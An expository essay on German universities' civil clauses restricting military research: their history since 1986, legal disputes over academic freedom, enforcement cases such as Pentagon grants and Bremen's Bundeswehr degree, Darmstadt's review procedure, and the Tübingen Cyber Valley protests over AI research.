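# Germany's university civil clauses and the restraint of military AI research

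## What a civil clause is and how the clauses spread, 1986 to 2017

A civil clause (Zivilklausel) is a rule or resolution that commits a German university to conduct research, and often teaching, only for civilian or peaceful purposes. The University of Bremen adopted the first in 1986, and by 2018 more than sixty institutions had one. The clauses mostly affect third-party funding, the project money that researchers raise from ministries, agencies and companies outside the university's regular budget, because military sponsors usually fund research at civilian universities this way. The clauses vary widely in wording and legal force. Lawyers disagree about whether a university may adopt one, since Article 5(3) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, guarantees the freedom of research and teaching.

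### The Bremen resolution and its forerunners

According to AStA der Universität Bremen (2014), the university's student union, the Bremen clause came out of a bargain over space research. The state government was pressing the university to take up the field. The academic senate, the elected body of professors, staff and students, suspected that military work would come with it and agreed only with the clause attached. In its resolution of 14 May 1986, the senate rejected any participation in research with a military use or aim. It also appealed to individual members of the university to refuse topics and money that "can serve armaments purposes", but set no procedure or penalty to enforce this. In 1991 the senate added a hiring rule that applicants were to do no armaments research at Bremen and should not come from that field.

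In January 2012 the senate voted to keep the clause, with 18 of 22 votes in favour, three abstentions and one against. The full resolution, printed in Universität Bremen's *Civilian Clause Confirmed* (2012), changed the original text, which had simply asked members to refuse topics and money that might serve armaments research. Under the new wording, the university is to discuss such cases and reject them "where need be". AStA der Universität Bremen's *AStA begrüßt Entscheidung im Akademischen Senat zum Erhalt der Zivilklausel* (2012) nevertheless welcomed the vote as a confirmation of the original text.

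The origin of the idea is less clear. In Times Higher Education's *Cyber agency puts German universities’ pacifism dilemma in focus* (2018), Klaus Boehnke, a social scientist in Bremen who studies the clauses, traced it to Japan. The Science Council of Japan, a national body founded in 1949, pledged in 1950 never to engage in research for war purposes and made a similar pledge in 1967. It reaffirmed both in 2017, two years after Japan's defence ministry opened its first fund to pay university researchers directly. According to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025), the council objected to government intervention in the funded research and asked for more money for civilian fields, where scientists direct their own work and publish freely.

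Germany also had its own precedents. The occupying powers banned military research at the Technical University of Berlin, which had worked on the V2 rocket. Under Allied pressure, the nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe committed itself in 1956 to peaceful purposes only. Bremen's clause was new because the university set the limit itself.

### What binds whom

Many clauses are resolutions of an academic senate or sentences in a mission statement (Leitbild). The Humanistische Union, a civil liberties association that favours the clauses, concedes in *Kriegsrelevante Forschung an deutschen Universitäten* (2014) that such a commitment is a declaration of intent and that breaking it has no legal consequences. The theological ethicists Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl point out in *Introducing civil clauses against expanding military research at German Universities* (2018) that a clause in the basic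 statute (Grundordnung), the university's own constitution, carries more weight than a senate resolution. Even in the basic statute, the clause is often in the preamble, far from any rules about contracts or staff.

Each of Germany's 16 states governs its universities through a higher education act. A civil clause in that act binds the state's universities, and their senates cannot repeal it. A state can also use its act to forbid civil clauses, as Bavaria has done since 2024.

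A clause's effect depends only partly on its legal rank, because even a resolution can restrict research if the university's administration has to apply it. The best example is the Berlin senate's 1991 resolution, reproduced in *Liste aktueller Zivilklauseln sortiert nach dem Datum ihres Bestehens* (2018), a compilation by Hochschulen für den Frieden, the campaign for the clauses. In doubtful cases, the applicant has to show that a project's aim is not primarily military. If doubts remain, the university will not administer the money or sign employment contracts with staff paid from it. The senate acknowledged that refusing to administer funds departed from the federal framework law on higher education. Also in 1991, Dortmund added a sentence to its model research contract obliging the client to use the results only for civilian purposes. In 2015, the Ostwestfalen-Lippe university of applied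 sciences wrote into its basic statute that it examines every third-party contract for peaceful and civilian aims before signing. Few of the other texts contain comparable provisions.

### "Should", "must" and "can serve"

The clauses vary more in their wording than the campaign's long list suggests. Under Tübingen's 2010 clause, teaching, research and study "should" (*sollen*) serve peaceful purposes. Freiburg's senate chose "must" (*müssen*) in 2014, but reserved the constitutional freedom of research in the same sentence, so the requirement gives way where a researcher would object. Darmstadt's 2012 statute combines stronger and weaker wording. Research is "exclusively" committed to peaceful goals and "should" fulfil civilian purposes. The statute then uses the indicative, under which research "is" directed towards civilian use, in particular where it develops and optimises technical systems.

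Kassel adopted Darmstadt's wording almost unchanged in 2013. Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl relay a critique that the clause has only symbolic value, because the word "should" leaves considerable leeway, no rule requires third-party funding to be made public, and no ethics committee checks compliance. Darmstadt, by contrast, had its ethics committee draw up a procedure.

A second difference matters more for technical research. Bremen's 1986 text covers whatever *can* serve armaments, while Dortmund's excludes only projects that are *recognisably* meant to serve military purposes. This difference affects dual-use research, which can serve both civilian and military ends. Horn (2012), a professor of public law at Marburg and an opponent of the clauses, lists medicine, materials, lasers, satellites, information technology and robotics as fields where dual use is routine. Under a literal reading of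 Bremen's text, a roboticist should turn down a purely civilian grant if the results could also guide a weapon. Dortmund's text allows the same project as long as no military aim is visible.

Other universities adopted intermediate rules. In 2013, Göttingen's senate decided that researchers must report dual-use projects to the university's leadership only if military use of the results is foreseeable. The Berlin senate admitted that nobody can protect results against military misuse by third parties. Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl borrow four questions for sorting hard cases: who pays, who sets the topic, who controls the results, and who decides on publication. A committee can answer these because they concern the contract rather than the technology.

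Clauses also differ in whether they use the word "civil" or "peaceful". Elena Bertram, writing in 2021 for the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, a group critical of the military, distinguishes civil clauses, which prohibit research for military purposes, from peace clauses, which require research to serve peace. She concedes that peace clauses are vaguer. Guidelines drafted at TU Darmstadt also distinguish peaceful goals from civilian purposes. Someone who thinks that an army deters war can call weapons research peaceful, but can hardly call it civilian. On wording alone, then, Dortmund's clause rules out a development contract for the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, while Tübingen's may allow one.

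### The second wave

Few universities adopted civil clauses until a dispute in Karlsruhe in 2009. The nuclear research centre, which had a clause dating from 1956, was merging with the University of Karlsruhe, which had none, to form the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Campaigners wanted the clause to cover the whole institute but lost, and it still applies only to the nuclear side. Students who were already protesting against tuition fees and university reforms nevertheless spread the campaign, and a national network coordinated it from 2011.

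The campaign's preferred tool was the student ballot. At Frankfurt, 76.3 per cent voted for a clause in January 2012. According to the Goethe-Universität, talks between the university's leadership, the student union and the senate followed, and the senate adopted a text in March 2013. News in November 2013 that the Pentagon had been paying for research at German universities further strengthened the campaign. By February 2017 the idea had reached faculty level. Hamburg's faculty of mathematics, informatics and natural sciences adopted its own clause, committing research, study and teaching to civilian questions and uses.

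A student ballot could also fail to produce a civil clause, as happened at Cologne. Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl wrongly write that the university decided in 2012 to do no military research. Two thirds of student voters had backed a clause in December 2010, according to a flyer by the local campaign group, the Arbeitskreis Zivilklausel der Universität zu Köln, but the senate took up the proposal only in July 2013 and rejected it. The Arbeitskreis (2013) gives the result as eight against, one in favour and one abstention. Michael Sachs, a legal scholar who advised the senate, also records the rejection. The group's *Senat der Universität Köln beschließt Friedensklausel* reports that on 25 March 2015 the senate accepted a milder text, under which the university contributes to sustainability, peace and democracy. By then a new state law required the university to adopt something of the kind.

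North Rhine-Westphalia's act of September 2014 explains much of the wave of new clauses. It committed the state's universities to peaceful goals and left the details to their basic statutes. By the dates in the campaign's list, 49 institutions adopted their first clause between 2011 and 2015, which fits Boehnke's figure of close to 50. Thirty of the 49 were in North Rhine-Westphalia and did so by amending their statutes in 2015. Some of these texts have little substance. Wuppertal's refers to the ethical principles in its own mission statement, and Bonn's encourages members to stress aspects that promote peace. The movement won the state law, but a count of clauses overstates how many universities settled the question through their own debates.

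Published totals also need care because sources count different things. Humanistische Union counted 14 universities in its 2014 article. The campaign's list has 24 institutions with a clause by the end of 2013, probably because it also admits looser wording, such as Kiel's Latin motto about peace. For 2018, the list has 64 institutions, including the Karlsruhe research centre, while Boehnke gave a total of about 60. *Zeitenwende?*, Rieck's (2024) paper for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, still gives about 60, while Altmann and colleagues give more than 70 a year later. Their figure includes research institutions, and a few more universities had adopted clauses in the meantime.

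### Which states wrote a clause into law

Sources differ on whether two or five German states have a civil clause. ver.di, the service-sector union, names only Bremen and Thuringia. Times Higher Education reported five states in 2018. Rieck also counts five, but he includes states that "have or had" a clause. The provisions themselves show why the counts differ.

| State | In force from | What the act provides |
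|---|---|---|
| Lower Saxony | 1993, dropped by 2002 | Research serves knowledge and its practical use for peaceful purposes |
| Thuringia | 2006, revised 2018 | In the 2006 text, responsibility for peace, among other values, guides universities |
| Hesse | 2010 | Researchers consider the social consequences of their findings and should report grave dangers |
| Brandenburg | 2014 | Each university has an ethics committee that advises on non-peaceful uses |
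| North Rhine-Westphalia | 2014 to 2019 | Universities are committed to peaceful goals; the basic statute settles the details |
| Bremen | 2015 | Universities pursue exclusively peaceful purposes and must adopt a civil clause |
| Saxony-Anhalt | 2020 or 2021 | Universities contribute to a peaceful world and consider how others may use their results |

The campaign lists the first six states. Without Lower Saxony, whose provision had lapsed, five remain for 2018, which is probably how that figure arose. Rieck also counts five, but he leaves out Hesse and Brandenburg, whose acts only call for reflection, reporting or advice, and adds Saxony-Anhalt. ver.di counts the states left after North Rhine-Westphalia's repeal and excludes those with weaker wording. On a strict reading of the wording above, only Bremen qualifies, because its act alone both limits universities to peaceful purposes and requires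 them to adopt a civil clause.

The Bremen law began with a motion by Tsartilidis, Tschöpe and Schön, members of the state parliament, asking the government to examine whether and how it could put a clause into law. The university was by then facing criticism for Pentagon-funded research. Parliament passed the act on 19 March 2015. Universities must adopt a clause and a procedure for keeping to it, but the obligations are weaker on practical matters. Money from the state or third parties "should" go only to projects with peaceful purposes, and a university "can" set up a commission. According to Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl, the act also has a transparency rule, under which a public database lists research projects with their funders and the sums paid.

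### The dispute over academic freedom

All sides accept that the constitution lets parliament limit many basic rights by ordinary statute, but that Article 5(3) gives no such permission for the freedom of research. Only another constitutional value can justify a restriction, and it must be weighed against the freedom of research in each case. These limits also bind public universities, so researchers can invoke the right against their own university's senate.

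Sachs (2013), in *Grenzen der Forschungsfreiheit und Aufnahme einer Zivilklausel in die Grundordnung*, held that even the cautious Cologne proposal would infringe researchers' freedom. Horn goes further and counts reporting duties and "should" clauses as infringements, since they aim to steer the choice of topics. The charge of infringement seems right for Berlin's rules on money and contracts. It is harder to accept for the Cologne text, which described the university as a civilian institution contributing to a peaceful society and prohibited nothing. Defenders can reply that a declaration without legal consequences takes away nobody's rights, but a clause that restricts no one will not stop a military project either.

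If a civil clause restricts academic freedom, something in the constitution has to justify the restriction. Erhard Denninger, a law professor in Frankfurt, found the justification in what he called the constitution's *Friedensfinalität*, its orientation towards peace. He wrote an opinion on the Karlsruhe case in 2009 and returned to the question in *Zivilklauseln und Wissenschaftsfreiheit des Grundgesetzes* (Denninger 2012). In Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl's summary of his argument, the Basic Law makes keeping the peace a mission of the state, so a clause that protects peace may limit academic freedom.

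Horn concedes that the command of peace has constitutional rank, through the preamble and Articles 1(2) and 26, but he disputes its content. Article 26 outlaws wars of aggression and other acts meant to disturb the peaceful coexistence of peoples, while Articles 24(2), 87a and 115a provide for collective security, armed forces and national defence. A constitution that sets up an army cannot contain a principle against everything military, and Sachs finds no such principle either. Denninger's case, as reported, is weakest here, because getting from "peace" to "no military research" requires the further premise that defence work endangers peace, which the Basic Law does not supply. Joachim Krause, a political scientist at Kiel, gave the example of his work with the defence ministry on lessons from the Afghanistan deployment for future missions meant to consolidate peace, which a clause would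 have hindered.

Among defenders of the clauses, Altmann and colleagues also argue that universities are not free if a shortage of funds pushes them towards military sponsors, and Humanistische Union adds that research done under secrecy clauses can hardly appeal to academic freedom. This is persuasive as a criticism of university finance, but it does not answer the objection of an individual researcher who wants a military contract.

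Sachs also argued that an infringement of academic freedom needs at least an act of parliament, and that North Rhine-Westphalia's law at the time left no room for a civil clause in a university's basic statute. The state's act of 2014 removed the second obstacle by requiring universities to regulate the matter in their basic statutes. Bremen's act of 2015 supplied the parliamentary basis, but neither act could supply the missing constitutional principle needed to justify the infringement.

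Herzmann (2011) argued in *Friedlichkeitsforderungen an die universitäre Forschung als rechtliche Sackgasse* that neither the autonomy of universities nor the constitutional goal of peace justifies a civil clause, whether the state or the university enacts it. In his view, the only lawful route is to add a sentence to Article 5(3) allowing statutes that prevent the military use of university research. Even then, he wanted universities to decide case by case, through their own procedures, to protect the autonomy of science.

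A ruling that Horn discusses limits the opponents' case. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld, if only just, a Hessian rule requiring researchers to consider the social consequences of their findings and to draw attention to grave dangers, including dangers to peaceful coexistence. Horn calls the rule a mere reminder, but it requires researchers to speak up about their work, which is hard to reconcile with his view that reporting duties infringe their freedom. Duties to reflect and inform are therefore much easier to defend constitutionally than a general ban on military research, whose constitutionality Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl still described as unresolved in 2018.

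## How universities applied the clauses when military funding was offered

In the best-documented disputes, between 2011 and 2017, no university used its civil clause to refuse military funding. Administrators accepted the projects and argued that they were basic research, or that working with the Bundeswehr is compatible with peaceful purposes. The evidence for enforcement is thin, but the clauses may have stopped some projects without leaving a public record, because researchers can quietly drop an application.

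### The Pentagon disclosure of November 2013

On 25 November 2013, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that the US Department of Defense had been paying for research in Germany. In *German universities conduct research on behalf of the Pentagon*, Burchard and Warnecke (2013) put the total at more than ten million dollars since 2000, spread over at least 22 universities and research institutes. The universities had publicised little of this, and the reporters found the projects by searching American databases.

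*War research* (Naumann, 2013) describes several military-funded projects. Munich's Ludwig Maximilian University received more than $470,000 in 2012 to improve military explosives, and Saarland University more than $120,000 to study the mathematical processing of language. At Marburg, the US Air Force paid about $70,000 for a study of how desert locusts navigate by the stars and the moon. The university called this basic research, but NDR reporter Benedikt Strunz called it weapons research because the scientists were also asking whether drones and guided munitions could use the locust's visual abilities.

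Other defences were more general. In Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Keine „Militärforschung"* (2013), the rector rejected the charge of military research, saying that the university worked exclusively for the good of society. Horst Hippler, president of the German Rectors' Conference, saw no reason to exclude the defence department of a close ally. Bremen also had to explain how the funding complied with its civil clause.

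The Greens in Bremen's parliament asked the state government (the Bremer Senat, not the university's academic senate) about the project. The government's reply, *Pentagon-Projekt* (2014), describes a study of metals in the atmosphere at heights of 70 to 140 kilometres. The researchers used measurements from the European environmental satellite Envisat to estimate how much meteorite dust enters the atmosphere. The Pentagon contributed $40,000 a year in 2011 and 2012, which paid for a doctoral position, and the results appeared in open journals.

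Nobody told the university's governing bodies about the project. The university thought basic research did not need a review, and its new procedure for doubtful cases took effect on 21 August 2012, after the project had been approved. The state government left the judgement to the university and reported no sign of a breach.

Critics judged the project by its funder. Humanistische Union found it absurd to call Pentagon-funded work purely civilian. *Zivilklausel und Rüstungsforschung* (2014), a pamphlet by the Bremen student group Arbeitskreis Militär & Universität, went further and linked the research to submarines and weapons systems, though nothing in the government's description supports that. FIfF, an association of computer scientists concerned with peace and social responsibility, has a better argument. According to FIfF, the Pentagon requires every project it funds to be usable for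 military purposes. If so, the university's defence fits the content of the research but not the 1986 clause, under which members were asked to refuse money that "can serve" armaments. Even under the milder resolution of January 2012, such cases were supposed to be discussed publicly.

The university had also tried to find out which older projects were relevant to the clause. It had run 4,370 projects between 2003 and 2011 and had no complete database of third-party funding, so it searched only the research and development contracts worth more than €20,000. It identified eleven relevant contracts, worth about €1.86 million in total, all from aerospace or defence companies, including Airbus, Astrium, OHB and Rheinmetall. Most of the titles look civilian, and the largest contract, at €742,846, concerned the upper stage of the Ariane 5 rocket. The clearest exception is a €20,400 study for Rheinmetall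 on detecting gunmen. The list omits the Pentagon's payment for 2011, which was about €29,000. Either the university did not count it as a development contract or it saw no connection with the clause.

The German defence ministry also funded universities with civil clauses. In 2013 the federal government named 26 universities that received the ministry's money, and Informationsstelle Militarisierung (2013) identified four with clauses: Tübingen, Rostock, Göttingen and Konstanz. Tübingen was due to receive €66,000 that year for medical research, from a budget line reserved for work of "predominantly military interest". Tübingen's clause may allow this because it mentions only peaceful purposes, but the budget line's condition would be hard to reconcile with a clause requiring civilian purposes.

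American funding continued after the disclosure. DW's *Pentagon funding German university research* (2019) reports that the magazine Der Spiegel counted 260 Pentagon grants worth $21.7 million since 2008. Universities in North Rhine-Westphalia were among the recipients, although state law at the time committed them to peaceful goals.

### The OHB professorship in Bremen

Two years before the Pentagon disclosure, OHB, a local manufacturer that supplies the Bundeswehr with reconnaissance satellites, openly asked the University of Bremen to change its clause. According to the university's *New Endowed Professorship for "Applied Space Technology"*, Christa and Manfred Fuchs of OHB agreed to give €165,000 a year for ten years towards a chair in space technology. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) was to provide half of the funding.

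*Star Wars Academy* (Jakob, 2011) reports that in June 2011 Marco Fuchs, the head of OHB, told a local newspaper that there would be no chair unless the university changed the clause. The rector, Wilfried Müller, replied a day later that the clause did need updating because the geopolitical situation had changed since the 1980s, but that the university would do this on its own initiative. The university management added in *University Management Stands by OHB Endowed Professorship* (University of Bremen) that the chair would concentrate on fundamental space research and that all the responsible bodies had approved it.

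Opponents objected to the money itself. In February, 63 Bremen academics, many of them retired, had protested in an open letter against companies' growing influence through endowed chairs, and the student union collected almost 1,000 signatures. A group of deans disagreed. Arnim von Gleich, a professor who supported the deans, cited the Srebrenica massacre and argued that the university should help protect people from violence, even if that meant defending them with weapons.

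The clause did not settle the matter, because a chair in fundamental research is not obviously armaments research and the text had no rule about a sponsor's other business. The academic senate kept the clause in January 2012. The company evidently dropped its condition, since Arbeitskreis Militär & Universität counted the Fuchs chair among the breaches in 2014.

At the start of that meeting, the rector said that a professor who broke the clause would face no disciplinary consequences. Streibl (2012) reports this in *Bremer Universität bestätigt Zivilklausel* and adds that the university's legal office had called the clause a moral appeal without sanctions. Streibl, a lecturer who helped draft the 2012 resolution, thought the clause still had some force. If staff refused to work on a professor's arms research, the management would have to protect them, and the university could withhold research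 money beyond the professor's guaranteed basic funding. Parts of the university had for years raised the clause in appointment procedures and in first talks with possible partners. If the clause had any effect in Bremen, it was probably at this early stage, before there was a contract to refuse.

### Hochschule Bremen's degree with the Bundeswehr

Böhm (2026), in *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen*, traces Bremen's 2015 law to repeated disputes over cooperation with the arms industry. The law soon faced a test at Hochschule Bremen, the city's university of applied sciences. The university's academic senate had already adopted a civil clause in June 2012, with one abstention and no votes against (Junge Welt, *Beschluß*, 2012). The clause commits study, teaching and research to "exclusively" peaceful purposes and rejects projects with a military use or aim.

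On 22 March 2016, the same senate voted by a clear majority to add a work-study version of its computing degree for women. The first partner was the Bundeswehr's training centre. Bremen's science department set out the terms in a report to a parliamentary committee, *Vorlage zur Sitzung des Ausschusses für Wissenschaft, Medien, Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit* (2016). Ten women were to study computing while training as civil servants for the technical branch of the Bundeswehr's administration. They would follow the ordinary curriculum, over which the Bundeswehr had no influence.

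The department saw no breach of the clause or the law. It argued that the constitution provides for the Bundeswehr as a defensive army, so cooperation with it is not unlawful in itself. It said contracts with military partners need a closer look than others, but it saw no sign of unpeaceful purposes in an ordinary computing degree. The state's justice department agreed. Bernd Hoppe, a lawyer in Kassel, disagreed in an opinion that FIfF summarises. The law requires *exclusively* peaceful purposes, and in his view the Bundeswehr's are not.

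The department considered the purposes of the university, which was teaching its usual degree, while Hoppe considered those of the partner. The act says that *universities* pursue exclusively peaceful purposes, which favours the department's reading. The university's own clause is harder to reconcile with that reading, since it also rejects participation in projects with a military aim, and training staff for the Bundeswehr comes close to that. But that part of the clause concerns research projects rather than degrees.

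A lecturer who had taught on the degree since it began in 2000 resigned from it in protest in an open letter that FIfF published. The cooperation still went ahead, and by November 2016 six women soldiers had enrolled, according to Radio Bremen's *Unterstützt die Hochschule Bremen den "Cyberwar"?* (2016). A university spokesman said they were training only for administrative work.

Campaigners had treated the case as a precedent for all civil clauses. Schulze (2017), in *Kooperationen Hochschule/Bundeswehr FINITO!*, complained that the university's management and the science department were ignoring Hoppe's opinion. He contrasted this with the Alice Salomon Hochschule in Berlin, which had no civil clause but whose academic senate decided in May 2017 to end a cooperation under which soldiers took courses in health and nursing management. In these two cases, a senate majority mattered more than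 a clause. Schulze, himself a campaigner for the clauses, credited the decision to the college's active student representatives.

### TU Darmstadt's review procedure

TU Darmstadt has a more detailed procedure than most universities for applying its clause to a particular project. The researcher first fills in a checklist of eight questions. TU Darmstadt's *Completing the Zivilklausel checklist* explains that the answers are meant to reveal possible problems and do not disqualify a project. The first five questions concern the research: whether it is purely basic research, whether its objectives are peaceful, whether its purposes are exclusively civilian, whether any military purposes go beyond protection, supply, reconnaissance and immediate defence, and whether the technical development is geared to peaceful uses. The other three are whether the client is a military body or arms company,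 whether the university might become dependent on the money, and whether military secrecy could restrict publication.

If the answers raise doubts, the researcher can drop the project, add a written explanation to the file, or ask the university's ethics commission for an opinion. The commission's statute, the *Satzung der Technischen Universität Darmstadt für die Bildung einer Ethikkommission* (2015), allows only three parties to submit a project: the project leader, an internal committee for interdisciplinary research, and the executive board member responsible for research. A student or colleague who suspects a breach has no right to start a review.

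The commission's ten members are five professors, two other staff, two students and a lawyer. It meets in private and can consult experts. If it has concerns, it must hear the project leader, who may revise and resubmit the proposal. It then writes an assessment of the case and votes to support the project or advise against it. The project leader receives the vote, and the executive board gets a copy for information.

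A commission vote against a project is not binding. Under the statute, university bodies should wait for the commission's vote before deciding whether research on human subjects goes ahead, but no such rule applies to reviews under the civil clause. The commission reports to the academic senate once a year and lists cases involving the clause separately.

TU Darmstadt had considered a stronger procedure. The guidelines accompanying its 2012 clause, drawn up after a year of discussion, envisaged an approval process for projects with military purposes, reasons that every member of the university could read, and sanctions to protect the senate's decisions. They also suggested partly compensating researchers for rejected projects. The 2015 statute contains none of these measures. The commission still meets, and the university has already announced its meetings for 2027, but the procedure mainly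 makes researchers think about their own projects.

According to Hochschulen für den Frieden's *Bestehende Zivilklauseln*, each applicant at TU Berlin is supposed to declare on the university's project form that the research does not serve military purposes, and the university's internal research fund does not pay for arms-related work. The declaration leaves a record even if it is false, whereas a Darmstadt researcher with doubts can decide not to consult the commission.

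### Ethics committees and disclosure rules

Many German universities also have a committee for the ethics of security-relevant research, known as a KEF. The model arose separately from the civil clauses, after two papers on making pathogens more dangerous caused an international dispute in 2012 and German scientists argued that they should regulate such work themselves. The research funder DFG and the national academy Leopoldina set up a joint committee in 2015 to promote this self-regulation. Its co-chair Britta Siegmund explained the system in an interview with Dreyer (2026), in *Militärforschung*.

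The joint committee's narrow definition covers only knowledge, products or technologies that a third party could use *directly* to do significant harm to people, their dignity or democracy. Siegmund said that little research meets it. As in Darmstadt, the lead scientist is responsible and can ask the committee for advice. Unlike Darmstadt's review, however, a KEF assesses how dangerous the results would be if misused, so a civilian virology project may need its attention while a routine Bundeswehr contract does not. A university that replaced its civil clause with a KEF would therefore no longer check whether research serves the military.

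Campaigners also want disclosure rules, because people outside a project can only object if they know about it. Bremen's government put its transparency rule in the same bill as the civil clause, the *Drittes Hochschulreformgesetz* (Bremer Senat, 2015). Göttingen's 2013 resolution provides for a yearly report to the senate on projects with a recognisably military purpose.

*Sicherheitstechnische und militärische Forschungsprojekte an niedersächsischen Hochschulen*, a list published by Lower Saxony's science ministry (MWK), gives the funder, dates and sum for each project. One entry shows that a Bundeswehr institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons paid Göttingen €24,966 in 2011 for work on breaking down chemical warfare agents, so the public can see that the money was military and the purpose protective. Informationsstelle Militarisierung objects that, without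 such a list, confidential contracts keep this information from the public. Disclosure does not prohibit any research, but it would have revealed the Pentagon grants without a search of American databases.

### Illustration: a model that tracks moving objects

Suppose a university group develops a computer vision model that detects and tracks moving objects in video. The transport ministry first funds a system that uses the model to warn of collisions between cars and cyclists at junctions. The defence ministry then pays the group to adapt the model to drone footage so that soldiers can track vehicles on the ground. Three tests for applying a civil clause to this work give different results.

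| Test | Transport ministry's project | Defence ministry's project |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the funder? | Civilian, so acceptable | Military, so excluded |
| What is the stated purpose? | Road safety, so acceptable | Military reconnaissance, so excluded if the clause requires civilian purposes |
| What could the results be used for? | Also military tracking, so excluded | Military tracking, so excluded |

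The funder test is the easiest to apply, but it would exclude Bremen's study of meteorite dust. It also misses some military research because, as Informationsstelle Militarisierung points out, the economics and research ministries also fund such work. The test of possible use, like a literal reading of Bremen's 1986 clause, would rule out much civilian computer vision, because almost any good tracking model could track tanks as well as bicycles.

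The stated purpose best distinguishes the two projects, but it depends on how the applicants describe their work, and they could describe both as "robust tracking in poor visibility". Darmstadt's checklist therefore includes a question about what the researchers are optimising the system for. Training data full of armoured vehicles, or a requirement that the model run on a particular military drone, would reveal more than the project's title.

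The defence project might still pass in Darmstadt. The checklist allows reconnaissance if it is limited to identifying threats, and it counts distinguishing combatants from civilians as a protective purpose. But its notes also give algorithms that make this distinction for combat drones as an example of problematic research. A group that added such a function to its tracking model could cite the checklist both for and against approval.

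Bremen's management treated its Pentagon grant as exempt from review because the grant paid only for basic research and allowed everything to be published. The same reasoning would exempt basic research on tracking that the defence ministry funded on those terms. Under the Darmstadt notes, however, even number theory has a military purpose if a defence ministry pays for it.

### Where excluded work can go

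When a university refuses a project, the research may still be done elsewhere. Carlo Masala, a professor at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, told Times Higher Education that the Fraunhofer society's applied-research institutes would take the money if civil clauses kept universities out. Fraunhofer researchers were already working on bulletproof glass and warheads for the US Army at the time of the Pentagon disclosure. The Bundeswehr also has its own universities in Munich and Hamburg, and in 2017 the government founded an internet security centre at the Munich one. Masala joked that he liked the clauses because "my competitors are out". The DLR, which helped to pay for the OHB chair, has its own space institute in Bremen, and the university's clause does not bind it.

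The defence ministry had plenty of money to spend on research elsewhere. The World Socialist Web Site (2014), a partisan outlet citing figures that the government gave the Left Party, reports more than 700 research contracts worth over €390 million in four years, or about €98 million a year, compared with €41 million a year between 2000 and 2010. Much of the money went to institutes outside the universities. Naumann gives only about €10 million a year for the ministry's contracts with research institutions, so the two totals must cover different kinds of spending. Both predate the rise in German defence spending after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the sums are probably much larger today.

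## The Cyber Valley protests in Tübingen and the dispute over AI research, 2018 to 2021

From 2018 onwards, activists in Tübingen invoked the civil clause against a whole AI research network, Cyber Valley, whereas the disputes in Bremen had concerned particular projects, a professorship and a degree. The clause bound only one member of the network, the University of Tübingen. The activists failed to extend it or to keep Amazon out of the city. In 2020 it emerged that a US intelligence agency was funding research at the university, which replied that it had already checked the project and found nothing wrong.

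### Members, money and research

The state of Baden-Württemberg, the Max Planck Society, the universities of Tübingen and Stuttgart and several companies launched Cyber Valley on 14 December 2016. The Max Planck Society runs research institutes outside the universities, including the Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen and Stuttgart. The companies were Bosch, BMW, Daimler, Porsche, the car suppliers IAV and ZF Friedrichshafen, and Facebook, which soon disappeared from the list. Amazon announced in October 2017 that it would join. Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik describe the research fields as machine learning, image recognition and robotics in *Verkübelt und verkabelt* (2023). The network also wanted to turn basic research into products quickly, mainly through start-ups.

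Most of the money came from the state. Its science ministry told Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik in November 2022 that it had spent about €165 million on the initiative since 2016 and had set aside another €180 million for buildings. According to the Max Planck Society's *Amazon wants to join Cyber Valley*, each industry partner was to contribute €1.25 million towards research groups. Marischka and Wetzel's *Die Produktionsbedingungen Künstlicher Intelligenz* gives a range of €1.25 million to €2 million. For seven companies, that makes roughly €9 million to €14 million. Even with other company funding, such as Amazon's research awards of €420,000 a year, the state's share was far larger. A civil clause based only on who pays would therefore give little reason to object to Cyber Valley.

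The critics pointed to the companies' military and intelligence business. *(Antimilitaristischer)Protest gegen KI-Forschungscluster in Tübingen*, a chronology by the pacifist association DFG-VK, gives three examples. ZF supplies the tank manufacturers Rheinmetall and Krauss-Maffei Wegmann, Daimler sells military trucks, and Amazon provides cloud services to the CIA.

### Tübingen's civil clause and its limits

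The University of Tübingen's academic senate adopted its civil clause in January 2010, after students proposed it, and the state government approved it that September. Universität Tübingen's *Erste umfassende Studie über Zivilklauseln an Hochschulen erschienen* (2013) quotes the clause, which is in the preamble to the basic statute: teaching, research and study at the university "should serve peaceful purposes", "enrich the coexistence of peoples" and take place "in awareness of the preservation of the natural foundations of life". The same sentence appears in Universität Tübingen's *Grundordnung* (2023).

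Because of the words "at the university", the clause does not apply to the companies or to the Max Planck institutes, which have the Max Planck Society's rules on research risks. It also does not cover the technology park on the Obere Viehweide, the hill above the town where Amazon wanted to build. Yet researchers worked across these boundaries. Two directors of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Michael Black and Bernhard Schölkopf, were to support Amazon's new centre as "Amazon scholars".

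In January 2013 the university itself described how to apply the clause as an open question. A year earlier, the vice-rector for research, Herbert Müther, had told a panel that it was enough to have the commitment in writing and that the Bundeswehr was welcome as a funder, according to an article by the Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI), which was not a neutral source. A member of the audience pointed out that the university already had a commission, dating from the early 1990s, to examine the social consequences of research. The senate regularly appointed its members, but the commission had never met.

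The university nevertheless cited the clause when people asked about Cyber Valley. In its published answers, it said that the clause and the Max Planck Society's rules excluded arms research, but conceded that others could use basic research for destructive ends. This was a weak guarantee, because the clause contains only a "should" and the university had accepted defence ministry money for medical research in 2013.

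### From the first rally to the Amazon vote

An alliance of local groups, the Bündnis gegen das Cyber Valley, held the first rally on 6 July 2018 under a slogan against selling off the city, the university and knowledge. Until then, few residents had known much about the project. The alliance later heckled a panel where Schölkopf and the mayor, Boris Palmer, presented Cyber Valley with no critics on the podium.

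On 29 November 2018 about 200 people demonstrated for science that serves people instead of "industry, surveillance and war". Students then occupied a lecture hall in the Kupferbau, the university's central lecture building, and stayed until shortly before Christmas. They wanted a say in university decisions, better basic funding, more openness about externally funded projects and a strong civil clause to prevent arms research. The protests led to a public debate in a packed lecture hall, where the rector and two computer science professors faced members of the alliance.

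Protesters at a rally in February 2019 went further and demanded that the clause cover the technology park, and with it all of Cyber Valley. DFG-VK reports that all the institutions and companies involved firmly rejected this demand. The university's senate could not have imposed it anyway, because it has no authority over a Max Planck institute or a company.

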